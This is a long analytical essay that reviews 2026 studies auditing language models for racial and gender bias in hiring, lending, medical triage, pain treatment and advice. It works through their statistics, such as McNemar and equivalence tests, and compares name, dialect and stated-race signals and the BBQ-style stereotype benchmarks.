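Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 language models. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, with the randomness of its answers set to zero.

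GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to the White name and no to the Black name in 953 pairs, and did the opposite in 443. The White names therefore received 510 more callbacks, and

510 / 24,024 = 2.12%.

The other 22,628 pairs had the same answer for both names, so McNemar's test, which Agarwal and colleagues also used, leaves them out. If race made no difference, each of the remaining 1,396 pairs, called discordant pairs, would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 698 to 698. With *b* for the larger count and *c* for the smaller, the test statistic is

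χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Because four pairs share each advertisement, they aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points.

Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. The gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after adjusting for the number of models tested. The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favours White names.

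| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 5.6% |
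| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's gap exceeds the human one, which they give as 1.6 percentage points. But the main estimate in Kline and colleagues' published paper is 2.1 points, about the same as GPT-3.5's. In relative terms, the companies' gap was larger. They contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so a White name made contact about 9% more likely. GPT-3.5's answer was yes for almost every applicant, so a White name made a yes only about 2% more likely.

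### Changed answers that cancel out

GPT-5.4-mini's answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so it has almost no average gap. GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case. Only 13% of its answers were yes, and in about 45% of those cases the candidate's otherwise identical partner got a no.

Neither model shows bias if bias means a difference in average callback rates between groups. But under Cook and Kazinnik's definition, a single pair of applications with different decisions would count as bias if the group signal in the names caused the difference.

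The experiment doesn't show that race caused the different answers. Each pair compares one Black name with one White name, and a model might also give different answers for two White names, such as Emily and Kristen. For a borderline candidate, almost any rewording could change the decision. A researcher could measure this instability by running the same profiles with two White names and then with two Black names. If 7.4% of those pairs also had different answers, GPT-5.4-mini would be sensitive to names in general and not to race. That would still be a flaw in a hiring tool, since applicants don't choose their names, but it would not be social bias.

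### Whether alignment training reversed the gap

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training explains the difference between GPT-3.5 and the newer models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use alignment training to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. On their account, early models reproduced a preference for White names from the training text, later alignment training overcorrected for it, and more recent methods have moved models towards neutrality.

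A general effort to avoid harm to disadvantaged groups could explain some of the evidence. The change appears in models from eight developers, and gender shows a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 other models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

But the older generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had also gone through alignment training, so the explanation would have to be a change in the type or amount of that training. The idea of a recent move towards neutrality fits OpenAI's models better than the rest. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the experiment, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The two Llama models came out four months apart, yet the smaller one favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger one by an insignificant 0.16. Developers also changed the training text and the size of their models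 over this period, so a better test would run the same pairs on one model before and after its alignment training.

### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Before 2026, researchers disagreed about the direction of bias in language models. In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues reported that 11 models favoured women and ethnic minorities in hiring evaluations, while Salinas and colleagues found the opposite in an overlapping set of models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Black women received the least favourable advice across the 42 prompt templates used by Salinas and colleagues.

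*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposed that such disagreements can come from the form of the question. It varied the name of the person asking for help with rent, medical bills or education costs. When 14 models rated one request at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the models ranked several requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White claimants. They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions lower, but the confidence interval just included zero, and there was no detectable effect for Black claimants.

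Lukk describes this as a change in the direction of bias, but the evidence for a full reversal is limited to Asian claimants, who had a small but significant advantage in one format and a small but significant disadvantage in the other. The reasons claimants gave for needing help mattered far more. When the models divided $10,000 among several claimants, those whose problems had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused their problems.

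The outcome a study measures can also change which gender appears to benefit. Gao and colleagues found that most newer models were more likely to offer interviews to women than to men. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries, and in every set-up the average estimate was higher for the male version of a résumé, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that difference came from descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers made the wording identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

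### A test of the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's pattern appears in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency). They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they combined each of 12 profiles with 40 names. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked applications in lists of four.

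The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. In each of the three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. Even if no real differences existed, about two of the 36 tests would be expected to reach the 5% level by chance. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, and none of the 36 differences was statistically significant after this correction. The difference for Black job applicants came close, with ratings 0.047 points higher than those for White applicants (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), and would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

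Being listed first affected an applicant's ranking about as much as any group signal did. It raised the applicant by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. These estimates are too uncertain to show that list position mattered more. Employers can correct for list position by averaging the rankings from several shuffled lists.

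Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error in one of their follow-up tests, which reworded the instructions. The test's schedule had put Black names on weaker applications more often than White names. Under the new wording, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of rewording shrank to 0.01 points. A paired test isolates the effect of a name only if every name appears on the same set of applications.

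### What a null result can rule out

A failure to find a gap may mean there is none, or that the test was too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the strength of their test by planting artificial gaps of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovered them. In the triage rankings, they measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smallest included zero. The analysis could therefore detect large gaps reliably, but not gaps as small as those Lukk reported.

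They also used equivalence tests. An ordinary test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. The researchers took their margins from Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. Their original sample of hiring rankings was too small to settle the question, so they added 600 lists, and they disclose that they did this after seeing the first estimate. In the combined data, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions higher than White applicants, with a standard error of 0.027. The 90% confidence interval used in this kind of test is

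0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027,

or about −0.036 to +0.052. Both ends are closer to zero than 0.067, so the data rule out a gap of that size in either direction.

This conclusion holds only for hiring, because the researchers did not enlarge the samples for lending and triage. The smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, two to three and a half times the margin, so a penalty of 0.067 positions could go undetected in either field.

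In hiring, the equivalence test compared only Black and White applicants, but Lukk found the ranking penalty of 0.067 for Asian claimants. The estimates for Asian job applicants are much less precise, so a reversal like the one Lukk reported for that group remains possible. Vohra and Ravikiran also let models give tied ranks, while Lukk asked for an order of priority. A model that has to put equal applicants in order may rely on the name or the position in the list, which could explain some of Lukk's ranking effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original requests on their own five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither differed significantly from zero.

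### Tests that a model can recognise

A transparent audit lists the same application four times with a different name on each copy, so it is obviously a test of fairness. In a disguised audit, the applications differ in quality, and the researcher rotates the names so that each group appears equally often at every level of quality and in every position.

In Lukk's experiment, the typical model divided the $10,000 equally in every transparent comparison of race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. This suggests that transparent audits understate bias, but some of the increase may be random variation. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so random variation can only increase the result. Disguised lists leave more room for such variation because their requests describe different problems. Lists in which all the names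 came from one racial group would show how much of the $121 is random.

Vohra and Ravikiran gave the five models transparent lists of job, loan and triage applications, and the models tied all four applicants every time. They also tied them every time when the copies had names from the same group and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so equal treatment of identical applications is not specific to race. The models may have detected a test, or they may simply have had no basis for preferring one copy.

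To find out whether the models recognised the audits, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked about its purpose. In multiple-choice answers, the models identified every transparent list as a fairness test. But they also chose that option for 70% of the disguised lists and for 74% of similar lists that contained no comparison between groups, so the option itself seems to have prompted the answer. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they called 89% of transparent lists a fairness or bias test, but only 2% of disguised lists and none of the single applications.

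This is reassuring for the experiment by Gao and colleagues, because they showed their models one candidate at a time. But it isn't conclusive, because a model's later description of a request may not reveal what influenced its original answer, and the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

### Do the two hiring studies conflict?

Gao and colleagues found nine models that favoured Black names, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable difference in any format. The two studies are most directly comparable on yes-or-no decisions about job applications. In Vohra and Ravikiran's data, Black applicants were 0.2 percentage points less likely than White applicants to get a yes, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely. Their test could reliably detect a gap of about 0.47 points, and seven of the nine gaps that Gao and colleagues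 found were larger than that, so a lack of statistical precision doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

Vohra and Ravikiran probably found such a small gap partly because few of their applicants were borderline. Their five models made 600 hiring decisions about Black applicants and 600 about White applicants, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. The narrow confidence interval also implies that few changes cancelled each other out. Most of the 12 profiles must have been clear acceptances or rejections, which no name could alter. In Gao and colleagues' much larger set of jobs and candidates, the name changed the answer in 2% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. The estimate from the 12 profiles is precise, but it is weak evidence about borderline applicants.

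The studies also tested different models, with only Qwen3.5-397B appearing in both. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' experiment. It could have done the same in Vohra and Ravikiran's if the other four models had an average preference of about half a point in the opposite direction. The job ratings, which can show differences too small to change a decision, suggest a slight advantage for Black names in four of the five models. On this evidence, the studies are compatible. A small preference for Black names seems common in recent models, but it is too weak to affect clear-cut cases.

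Real hiring systems may behave differently from both experiments. The researchers used short prompts and mostly switched off step-by-step reasoning. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. More realistic prompts may instead widen the gap. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent them.

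An employer testing its own system would learn most from the résumés of past applicants who narrowly passed or failed. It could run each résumé under several names from each group, with the same prompt and settings as in real use. Differences between names within a group would show how unstable the decisions are, and any larger difference between groups would be evidence of social bias.

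## Whether different signals of the same group give the same result

The hiring experiments mostly signalled race with a name, while the loan experiments stated it or suggested it with a university or neighbourhood. Researchers often describe all these results as effects of "race", which makes sense only if a model responds similarly to different signals of the same group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption with 14.8 million requests for advice that paired the same question with different signals of the user's race or gender.

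### Four ways to signal race

The questions were about health, salaries and the law. One user had two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor. Another had an offer from a technology company in Seattle and asked what salary to request. The models had to reply with "yes", "no" or a number. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, so they could treat any gap between groups as bias.

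They compared four kinds of signal:

- **A name**, in the kind of note a chatbot keeps about a user, such as "User name is Tyrone". Three published sources supplied 200 names each.
- **Dialect.** A small language model rewrote each question in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the results. "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The comparison was the original question in standard English, with no signal added.
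- **An earlier conversation** between a chatbot and an American whose race and gender the researchers knew. One was about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power.
- **A statement**, such as "User is a Black male".

The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and the much more capable GPT-5.2.

### Comparing the changes

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues took a model's average answer with a signal and subtracted its average answer without one. If a model suggested a salary of $120,000 to an anonymous user and $121,000 to users with Black-associated names, the shift was $1,000. This gave a list of shifts for each signal, one per question. The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between pairs of lists. It is close to 1 if two signals have their larger and smaller effects on the same questions, and close to 0 if the shifts are unrelated.

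| Signals of the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other signals | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other signals | 0.49 |

The name lists had few names in common, so the correlation of 0.99 shows that a name test is highly repeatable. But the same models reacted quite differently to other signals of the same group, so the correlation doesn't show that the test measures a general response to race.

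Random variation may partly explain dialect's low correlation. Each question had one dialect version but 100 versions with Black-associated names from each list, so the averages for names are more stable.

The correlation between Black and White users was 0.98 when the signal was the same, while the correlation within the same group was 0.66 when the signals differed. How the researchers signalled race therefore affected the pattern of answers more than which race they signalled. For example, adding a line about the user's name seems to change the answers in much the same way whether the name is Tyrone or one that suggests a White user.

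A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out bias. Suppose Black-associated names shift three salary suggestions by $0, $1,000 and $2,000, and White-associated names shift them by $500, $1,500 and $2,500. The correlation is 1, but each suggestion is $500 lower with the Black-associated names.

### When the direction of the gap changes

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users for the same type of signal. If a model told 52% of Black users and 50% of White users to see a doctor, the ratio would be 1.04. Names and earlier conversations usually gave ratios near 1, while dialect and statements often gave ratios further from 1.

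The researchers compared signals across nine combinations of three models and three subjects. They counted a reversal if one signal gave a ratio above 1, another gave a ratio below 1, and the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. They found reversals in eight of the nine combinations for race and in eight for gender. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for instance, answers were more favourable for Black users with some signals and less favourable with others.

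They also found that in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, an audit with only one signal would disagree with the direction that most signals supported. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations for race and earlier conversations did so in five, whereas names rarely did.

The 32.4% is better read as the risk that one signal misleads an auditor about how the model responds to the others. Tonneau and colleagues describe these as cases in which a single-signal audit would misstate the direction of the gap, but if race has no single effect on a model, as they conclude, the majority direction isn't the true one either. A model could give slightly better legal advice to people with Black-associated names and worse advice to people who write in dialect, and both tests would be correct.

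### Whether the model can tell the user's race

The differences may arise because some signals reveal race more clearly than others. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. When a prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" more than 99% of the time, and OLMo-2 did so 65% of the time.

The implicit signals were much weaker. Llama answered "Black" for 14.5% of the dialect prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. For Black-associated names, the rate was between 4.7% and 11.2% for Llama and between 8.6% and 35.6% for GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names. For earlier conversations, the rate was below 2% in every model. The models that Keita and colleagues tested identified Black applicants far more often, but the résumés in that study combined a name with pronouns, memberships and other clues.

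The results for names suggest that recognising race can't fully explain the shifts in the answers. GPT-5.2 was about four times as likely to recognise Black users from one list of names as from another, yet different lists produced almost identical shifts.

Another possible reason is that each signal changes the text in other ways. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the school grade a reader needs. Earlier conversations raised the grade and dialect lowered it. The type of signal accounted for 45% of the variation in grade.

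To compare the two explanations, they fitted an equation of this form for each model and subject:

answer = *a* × (race the model inferred) + *b* × (race the researchers signalled) + *c* × (reading grade) + (a constant for each question).

When giving health advice, Llama was 5 percentage points more likely to recommend medical care if it inferred that the user was Black than if it inferred that the user was White (*a* = 0.050). Each extra grade of reading difficulty reduced the probability by 1.2 points (*c* = −0.012), so a difference of about four grades mattered as much as the inferred race. *b* was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero.

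Reading grade had a significant effect in all nine combinations, and inferred race had one in every combination except GPT-5.2's health and legal advice. These estimates are weaker evidence than a paired test, because the researchers controlled which signal a model received but not which race it inferred. A prompt that leads a model to answer "Black" may also differ from other prompts in ways that reading grade doesn't capture.

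### A dialect gap without racial recognition

OLMo-2 never answered "Black" when given a question in African American Vernacular English. Yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with Black-to-White ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three subjects. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that wording can change a model's behaviour even when the model makes no measurable inference about race.

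OLMo-2 may associate the dialect with Black speakers internally but not report it when asked. The model answered "White" for nearly every implicit signal, so its answers reveal little about what it has learned. It may also have reacted to grammar, informality or a small change in meaning. "Done" often marks a completed event in this dialect, so a model might take "I done had unexplained weight loss" to mean that the problem was over.

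A researcher could test these possibilities by adding questions in informal standard English with the same reading grade, and by rewording the dialect questions to make clear that the symptom continues. A comparison with a dialect associated with White speakers would be harder to interpret, because that dialect would also suggest a region or social class.

Under a mechanism-neutral definition, OLMo-2's response counts as bias whichever explanation is right, as long as the translation kept the facts the same. If OLMo-2 reacted only to grammar, a definition that required the model to use race as evidence would exclude the case. In Tschantz's terms, the dialect would then have proxy capacity and proxy use but no capacity-induced use.

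*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024) as finding that models make covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. Tonneau and colleagues later compared dialect with other signals and showed that a test based on names can miss a model's response to dialect.

### What else a stated race changes

Stating a person's race means the model doesn't have to infer it, but the wording can be unusual. American writers often mention when someone is Black but not when someone is White, a pattern linguists call markedness. "Black president" is therefore a more familiar phrase than "White president".

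Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, inserted racial labels into sentences such as "A ... cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The models misclassified sentences about White people as negative unusually often. Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize that the models were reacting to the odd wording rather than showing bias against White people. An auditor can at least find out which label changes the classification by adding a third version that doesn't mention race.

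Stating a person's race can also bring out a stereotype that a name barely triggers. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent profiles of people. Command R+ made 60% of people politically conservative when the prompt described them as White, but 14% when it gave them White-associated names. In the other three models, political views differed little between stated race and names.

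GPT-4o-mini also associated the names with religion, making 80% of the people with White-associated names Jewish and 46% of those with Black-associated names Muslim. Each percentage comes from only 50 profiles, and the models are old, but the results show that a name can convey much more than race.

The same paper describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 ranked applicants for medical residencies. GPT-4 favoured Black and Hispanic applicants in several specialties when their résumés stated their race, but much less strongly when only a surname suggested it.

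### Stereotype questions without group labels

Many evaluators test for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions instead of requests for advice. Parrish and colleagues published a widely used set, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA), in 2022. One question describes an old man talking to a much younger man in a park and asks who has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". In another version, the old man is helping the younger one remember the details of a party, so the right answer is the younger man. The first version tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when the text doesn't give the answer, and the second tests whether it does so even when the text contradicts the stereotype.

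Each scenario also comes with an opposite question, such as who has a good memory. A model that always picks the old man will then match the stereotype half the time and contradict it half the time. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

*S* = (1 − *A*) × (2*s*/*n* − 1),

where *A* is the share of "unknown" answers, *n* is the number of other answers and *s* is the number of those that match the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 30 of 100 questions, matches the stereotype in 50 and contradicts it in 20. The score is 0.70 × (100/70 − 1) = 0.30, which is simply the 30 extra stereotypical answers divided by all 100 questions. A score of 0 can mean that the model always answered "unknown", or that its guesses went equally often in both directions.

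In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced group labels with characteristics. For example, "an old man" became "Person A", and a separate line said that Person A had wrinkles. They took 140 candidate characteristics from a database of common associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 on which people agreed substantially. None of the characteristics for race reached that level of agreement, so the final questions cover age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status.

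| Models | "Unknown" when group stated | "Unknown" when group suggested | Bias score when stated | Bias score when suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight downloadable models | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The table covers only ambiguous questions. When the text supplied the answer, both kinds of signal gave bias scores close to zero. GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when the group was only suggested, but its guesses were not much more likely to match a stereotype than to contradict it. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would overstate its stereotyping.

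Vedula and colleagues checked that the new format alone did not make the downloadable models guess. When they replaced the clues with irrelevant facts, such as Person A having a blue pen, the models answered correctly at least 93% of the time. But a blue pen gives no reason to choose either person, whereas a line about wrinkles just before a question about memory can look like a hint that the model is supposed to use. A fairer comparison would put the explicit label in the same position, as in "Person A is old. Person B is young." Without that comparison, some of the increase from 0.05 to 0.31 may come from the position and apparent purpose of the clue. The original BBQ questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the scores with explicit labels look better.

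Some clues are hardly implicit. "Person A is homeless", the clue for poverty, tells the model directly about the person's circumstances.

Caste had the highest average score for suggested groups, at 0.60. Vedula and colleagues report that gender had the lowest average, but their figures don't seem to match this. If all six categories count equally, the overall average implies a gender score of about 0.25, which is higher than the scores for region (0.15) and religion (0.11). Three of the eight downloadable models scored above 0.30 on gender.

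Adding five worked examples and a fairness instruction to the prompt reduced the average score from 0.31 to 0.06, but the score for caste was still 0.23. A fairness instruction without examples reduced the average to 0.13.

Bai and colleagues found a related contrast in 2025, in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*. According to Vedula and colleagues, Bai's team replaced group labels with names and had models pair the names with words or make comparative judgements in short scenarios. A model that passes a direct test may still link a woman's name with a stereotypical word. Such a link is weaker evidence about lending or hiring than a changed decision, because lenders and employers don't need a model to pair words.

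Whether a signal is explicit or implicit doesn't reliably predict whether a test using it will reveal bias. Bai and colleagues used names to uncover associations that explicit tests missed. In an example from ImplicitBBQ, Llama 3.1 8B declined to choose when the prompt used the label "Muslim" or the name "Mohammed", but gave a stereotypical answer when the prompt described someone who prayed five times a day.

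### Names and stated race in pain treatment

In the pain-treatment audit from November 2026, the researchers expected names to reveal a bias that direct statements of race and sex concealed. The main comparison used 50 cases written by a clinician. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. The researchers changed the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by using one of ten first names for each group. Pronouns still indicated sex in the name version.

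None of the audit's 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Six were significant under a less strict correction applied separately to each model and outcome. In all six, the case stated the patient's race, and the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or more opioid treatment than a White man. Human doctors have tended to do the opposite, undertreating Black patients' pain.

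DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's when the case stated race, and 0.140 points higher when it gave only a name. Only the first difference passed the less strict correction, but the two are almost the same size, so these results don't show that stated race had an effect and names did not. To show that the signals differ, a researcher has to test the difference between the two estimates.

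Whether the signals agreed also depended on the model's settings. When the researchers switched on DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, the difference for stated race stayed at 0.150 points, while the difference for names fell to about −0.07. The estimates for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women moved the same way, so the model may mainly have changed its ratings for the White men in the comparison.

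In a separate set of six cases, the measured gap depended on which name represented White men. Gemma 3 rated patients from other groups an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a small bias against White men.

The audit also measured a "noise floor", which is how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. With race stated, Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of repeated pairs. The rate was 18.8% when the patient's identity also changed, so nearly all of those changes would have happened without a change of identity.

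These results are fairly strong evidence against large differences in pain ratings. In the 50 cases, the data ruled out any gap of more than about a quarter of a point between a White man and another patient. The evidence against differences in treatment is weaker, because for some models the data did not rule out gaps of up to about 16 percentage points in opioid offers.

An earlier version of the test could not have found bias because it included the patient's own pain rating, which two of the four models copied every time.

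### Gender in résumés that a model writes

A model can also add group signals to text it writes. *Automating Inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, reports an experiment in which six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in each prompt.

The researchers removed direct references to gender and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify the assigned gender from the remaining text. It was right 81% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time if the two genders were equally common. Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) reports that the résumés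 for women put more emphasis on friendliness and willingness to help colleagues.

An applicant who has a chatbot write their résumé and then deletes their name may therefore still signal their gender to the employer. The signal comes from what the model associates with women and men, since the applicant didn't choose the wording. The 81% figure measures proxy capacity rather than proxy use.

In a separate test, the researchers had the models score the résumés. According to Antipov, the scores changed when the researchers altered the stated gender on the same résumé, and they were also affected by the different wording models had used for men and women. A woman could therefore lose points because of how one model described her, and again because the résumé scored by another model stated her gender.

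In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, they scored about 2.7% lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. These gaps nearly cancelled out, so the average gap across all occupations was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains some of the disagreement, but studies have also used different models, signals and types of question.

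The researchers found that names and stated gender usually led to the same conclusion about pay. In occupations with a large gender pay gap, five of the six models suggested lower salaries for women, whether a name signalled gender or the prompt stated it. The sixth, GPT-5.4, suggested higher salaries for women when a name signalled gender. An employer that used GPT-5.4 but relied on the results for the other five would have wrongly expected it to suggest lower salaries for women.

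More neutral language may not fully protect applicants either, at least with human employers. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs.

### When one signal is enough

A test with one signal can still answer a specific question well. If a lender's form contains a name but no free text or earlier conversation, the lender has good reason to test names and no reason to translate the form into another dialect. The lender may learn little about race in general, but the result applies to the system that applicants will face. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend testing signals that people use, since a model's response to a signal matters only if the signal occurs in practice.

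The defence is weaker for a general chatbot, whose users may reveal their race through names, dialect and past conversations, often at the same time. Tonneau and colleagues tested one type of signal at a time, so their results don't show whether the effects add up, cancel out or change when signals appear together. An auditor could find out by testing combinations that are common in real messages.

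The size of the gap between groups also depends on how often people send each signal. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's Black users write in dialect and get correct legal advice 5 percentage points less often than everyone else, while the other 90% get the same quality of advice as White users. The average gap between Black and White users is then 0.5 points. A test of names would show no gap and a test of dialect would show a gap of 5 points, but calculating the average from either test would also require knowing what share of Black users write in dialect.

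Tonneau and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report the result for each signal separately, along with the range, instead of combining them into one figure for race. An auditor who has tested only names can report that a model's salary advice didn't change with the user's first name, but not that the advice is free of racial bias.

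## Experiments that look for the cause of a group difference

An auditor who finds that a model charges Black applicants more can investigate the reason by changing something other than the applicant. If a lender practises statistical discrimination and also applies a fixed penalty to one group, the difference between its estimates for two applicants with the same score is

gap = *d* + (1 − *w*) × (*A* − *B*).

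Here *A* and *B* are the averages the lender believes the two groups have, *w* is the weight on the individual score, and *d* is the fixed penalty, which might come from dislike. If *A* − *B* is 40 points, *w* is 0.8 and *d* is 5, the gap is 13 points. Better information about the applicant might raise *w* to 0.95, which would reduce the gap to 7. Perfect information would reduce it to 5, so the gap that remains is an estimate of *d*.

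For a language model, that remainder is hard to interpret because it could come from hostile training text, an unfamiliar name, the model imitating a prejudiced person, or training meant to prevent discrimination. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the role a model plays, comparing models before and after a stage of training, editing models' internal calculations, and letting models learn from their own decisions.

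### Giving the model a loan officer's race

Cook and Kazinnik repeated their loan experiment with a prompt that described the model as a white, Black or Latino loan officer. They based the design on research by Frame and colleagues, who found that minority applicants were less likely to get approval from white officers and that the gap was smaller with minority officers.

The table shows how many more basis points each model charged Black applicants than white ones when the form stated the applicant's race. A negative number means Black applicants paid less.

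| Model and form | Officer's race not stated | White officer | Black officer | Latino officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3, short | 20 | 31 | −37 | 1 |
| Mistral v0.3, long | 14 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Command R, short | −97 | 42 | 92 | −1 |
| Command R, long | 23 | −80 | −174 | −153 |
| Command R+, short | 10 | 30 | −4 | 5 |
| Command R+, long | 16 | 69 | 12 | 32 |

An applicant's chance of repaying a loan shouldn't depend on which officer reads the form. If Mistral had used race only to infer risk, it should have given the same quotes under every officer, but on the short form its quotes clearly differed. Cook and Kazinnik take the officer results as further evidence of "a substantial role for taste-based discrimination", but admit that they cannot cleanly identify which cause matters most.

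The results are evidence against a fixed estimate of risk, but only weak evidence of dislike. A model that has learned to predict text may respond to "you are a white loan officer" by producing what such a person would probably say. Its training text is likely to include reports of white officers treating Black applicants worse, and it could reproduce that behaviour without disliking Black applicants.

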